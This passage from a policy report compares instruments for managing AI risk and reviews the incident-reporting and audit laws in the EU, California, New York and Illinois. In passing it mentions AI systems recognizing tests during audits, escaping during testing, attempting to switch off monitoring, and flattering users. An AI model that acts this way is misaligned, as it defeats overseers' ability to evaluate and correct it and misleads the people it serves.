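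With these efforts, the average estimate fell from 21.5 to 12 percent for dangerous capabilities, from 16.6 to 7 percent for competition between developers, and from 18 to 11 percent for centralized power. Inequality and unemployment (11 percent) and environmental harm (12 percent) also stayed above 10 percent. One expert explained that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which technical fixes alone can't easily change. The ranking supports a central claim of the middle positions, that slow social harms belong on the same list as weapons and dangerous capabilities.

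The percentages should be read with caution. Saeri and colleagues describe them as a summary of expert belief, and the definition of catastrophe is broad. It includes more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output. Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. The survey also described the precautions only briefly, so the experts may have imagined different ones.

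Five years is also too short to judge gradual erosion fairly. If people lose most of their influence over 30 years, very little of the damage may be visible by 2030. The experts ranked overreliance on AI and its unsafe use twentieth by severity but eighth in a separate list of top concerns, which suggests that the severity scale missed something.

The experts rated AI users and the affected public as the most vulnerable groups, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments as the most responsible for reducing the risks. Saeri and colleagues argue that a safeguard on one model can reduce many risks at once, while action by its users may come too late to prevent the worst harms. Narayanan and Kapoor instead prefer defences outside the model. The phishing example supports their view, because the model lacks the context it would need. But OpenAI could have stopped the attack on Hugging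 Face before any outside company had to defend itself, which supports the view of Saeri and colleagues.

### Six instruments compared

The ratings in the table are inferences from the arguments and evidence so far. No study has tested these instruments side by side.

| Instrument | If harm is abrupt | If harm is accidental | If harm is gradual | Law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Helps only if smaller failures come first | Strong, because one company's failure can warn others | Weak, because slow harm may have no date or single cause | In force in the EU and California; starts in New York and Illinois in January 2027 |
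| Independent audits | Useful beforehand, but a capable system may recognize a test | Strong, especially for checking repairs | Useful only if auditors measure what people are losing | Illinois requires them from 2028 |
| Liability | May deter recklessness; useless after an unrecoverable disaster | Strong where victims can trace the cause | Weak, because victims can rarely prove what harmed them | New York and Illinois let the state seek penalties but give victims no new right to sue |
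| Limits on deployment in essential institutions | Little help against a system that escapes during testing | Contains the damage and preserves a fallback | Strongest, but costly for a country that acts alone | EU duties for sensitive uses start in December 2027 |
| Open model releases | Risky, because nobody can recall a released model | Mixed: outsiders can find faults, but flawed copies stay in use | Mixed: power over AI spreads, but so does pressure to automate | EU duties for the riskiest models apply to open ones too |
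| Pauses | Strong if they start in time and cover every leading developer | Useful for repairs | Weak, because the incentives remain when the pause ends | Developers' pauses in 2026 were voluntary |

Narayanan and Kapoor say liability suits AI better than trying to identify every risk beforehand, but they note that people may be unable to show what caused a harm and that fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products. The difficulty of showing cause matters most for gradual harm, since a worker whose bargaining power has declined over ten years has no obvious person or company to sue.

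Limits on deployment are the most effective protection against gradual erosion because they keep institutions dependent on people. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn that rules for whole sectors can be too broad. If a rule treated all AI use in insurance as high-risk, it would burden harmless uses, such as reading scanned forms, as much as rejecting claims. They also object to rules that classify every decision as either fully automated or human, because companies then gain nothing from developing better ways to supervise AI. A narrower rule could apply to particular decisions, such as denying medical care, and require enough trained staff to take over if the system failed.

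### What the law can detect

Four laws already contain a duty to report serious AI failures, although two of them have not yet taken effect.

| Law | Start of the incident duty | Models covered | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | General-purpose models with systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Without undue delay |
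| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Above 10²⁶ training operations | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Above 10²⁶ training operations | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Above 10²⁶ training operations | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |

The EU rules require developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them for weaknesses and to document and report serious incidents. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that an open licence does not remove these duties, and that models released before August 2025 get a transition period. The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, security and how developers monitor models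 after release.

Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. This gap is worrying because the law's main value is to make people aware of failures.

The American laws closely resemble one another. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that New York adopted California's computing threshold and dropped its own test based on training costs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws.

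Illinois goes further on audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes its law as the first in the country to require independent audits of large AI developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain each deviation. Technology distributor Carahsoft's summary puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent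 of annual revenue.

All three state laws are much better suited to sudden harm than to slow harm. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A loss of control that injures one person is also reportable. But if an AI system caused 10,000 separate losses of $100,000 each and injured nobody, no single loss would come near the threshold, even though the total would be $1 billion.

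The reporting forms will have the same limitation. Reports under New York's law must give the date of the incident and the reasons it qualifies, according to the risk-management publisher IRMI. The hospital software that passed over sicker Black patients did so for as long as hospitals used it, so there was no single date to report. A slow loss of bargaining power or public trust would fit the form even less well. The public will be able to file reports in New York and Illinois, which may bring in cases that companies overlook, but those reports must also describe a qualifying incident.

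Illinois officials will also publish aggregated information about the incidents they review. This could reveal patterns across companies, such as repeated attempts to switch off monitoring, but only among events that companies have to report.

The EU has a somewhat better chance of detecting slow harm. Its definition of a serious incident includes a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. Hiring software that had discriminated for years could in principle be reported even though the harm had no clear beginning, but only if someone discovered the discrimination. The main duties for sensitive uses such as employment, education and credit scoring also do not apply until 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

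A law aimed at gradual harm would need to require regular measurement, even when nothing had visibly gone wrong. Every large hospital using AI to allocate care could report each year how sick the accepted and rejected patients were. Large employers could report how many important decisions staff had changed after an AI recommendation. Officials could then compare these figures over time, as they do for unemployment, although companies might learn to improve the figures without improving anything else.

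Congress may soon change the American rules on AI. No federal law overrides state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026), but Democrats will take control of the House in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to rewrite the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, so that it overrides only weaker state laws, expands incident reporting and adds audits of AI systems that help build new ones. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia opposes a proposal to block state rules for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). A three-year block would especially hinder states' response to slow harms, which they may learn to recognize only as the harms develop.

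### The charges of complacency and distraction

People who expect abrupt harm call the middle positions complacent. The AI Futures Project argues that even if dangerous AI is decades away, leaving the next generation unprepared would be a betrayal. It compares this to antibiotic resistance and climate change, where people now wish earlier generations had acted while the problem was easier to solve.

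In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "normal" never meant harmless or predictable. They compare AI to electricity and point out that chatbots' harmful flattery surprised most observers. Because they expect more surprises, they want institutions that can respond quickly, and they now say their essay should have applied resilience to diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. They also argue that people can shape AI's effects at many points between a new capability and its use, so the speed of technical progress matters less than their critics think.

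This answers the charge for harms that depend on wide use, but it is less convincing for harms that begin inside a laboratory, as the July attack did. The charge also fits some middle positions badly. Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of control that may be permanent, so it would be unfair to accuse them of thinking that ordinary politics will solve the problem.

The opposite criticism is that worrying about superintelligence distracts people from harm that is already happening. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nonproliferation draws attention away from sturdier defences, and that safety research concentrates too much on dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project says the claim about research is false, because papers on problems such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. By its rough estimate, Microsoft alone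 had over 400 people working on bias, privacy and fairness in 2024, compared with about 125 researchers working on catastrophic risk at all companies combined.

Those figures show that catastrophic risk has not taken over AI research. They don't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower complaint, because a researcher who studies bias in a model isn't necessarily studying how criminals use AI or what happens after a hospital buys an AI tool.

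Since the AI Futures Project wrote that no law on catastrophic misalignment had passed, California, New York and Illinois have adopted laws aimed at catastrophic harm. Over the same period, the EU postponed its main duties for sensitive uses of AI, and Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a version based on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado was facing lawsuits from xAI and the US Justice Department at the time, so concern about superintelligence is a poor explanation for the change. Most state AI laws still deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

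Despite these charges, the two camps agree on several policies. Both support transparency rules, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and international cooperation, and the AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". Narayanan and Kapoor warn that even these relatively easy measures will be very hard to carry out, and that if governments can't manage them, they have little hope of managing the more drastic ones.
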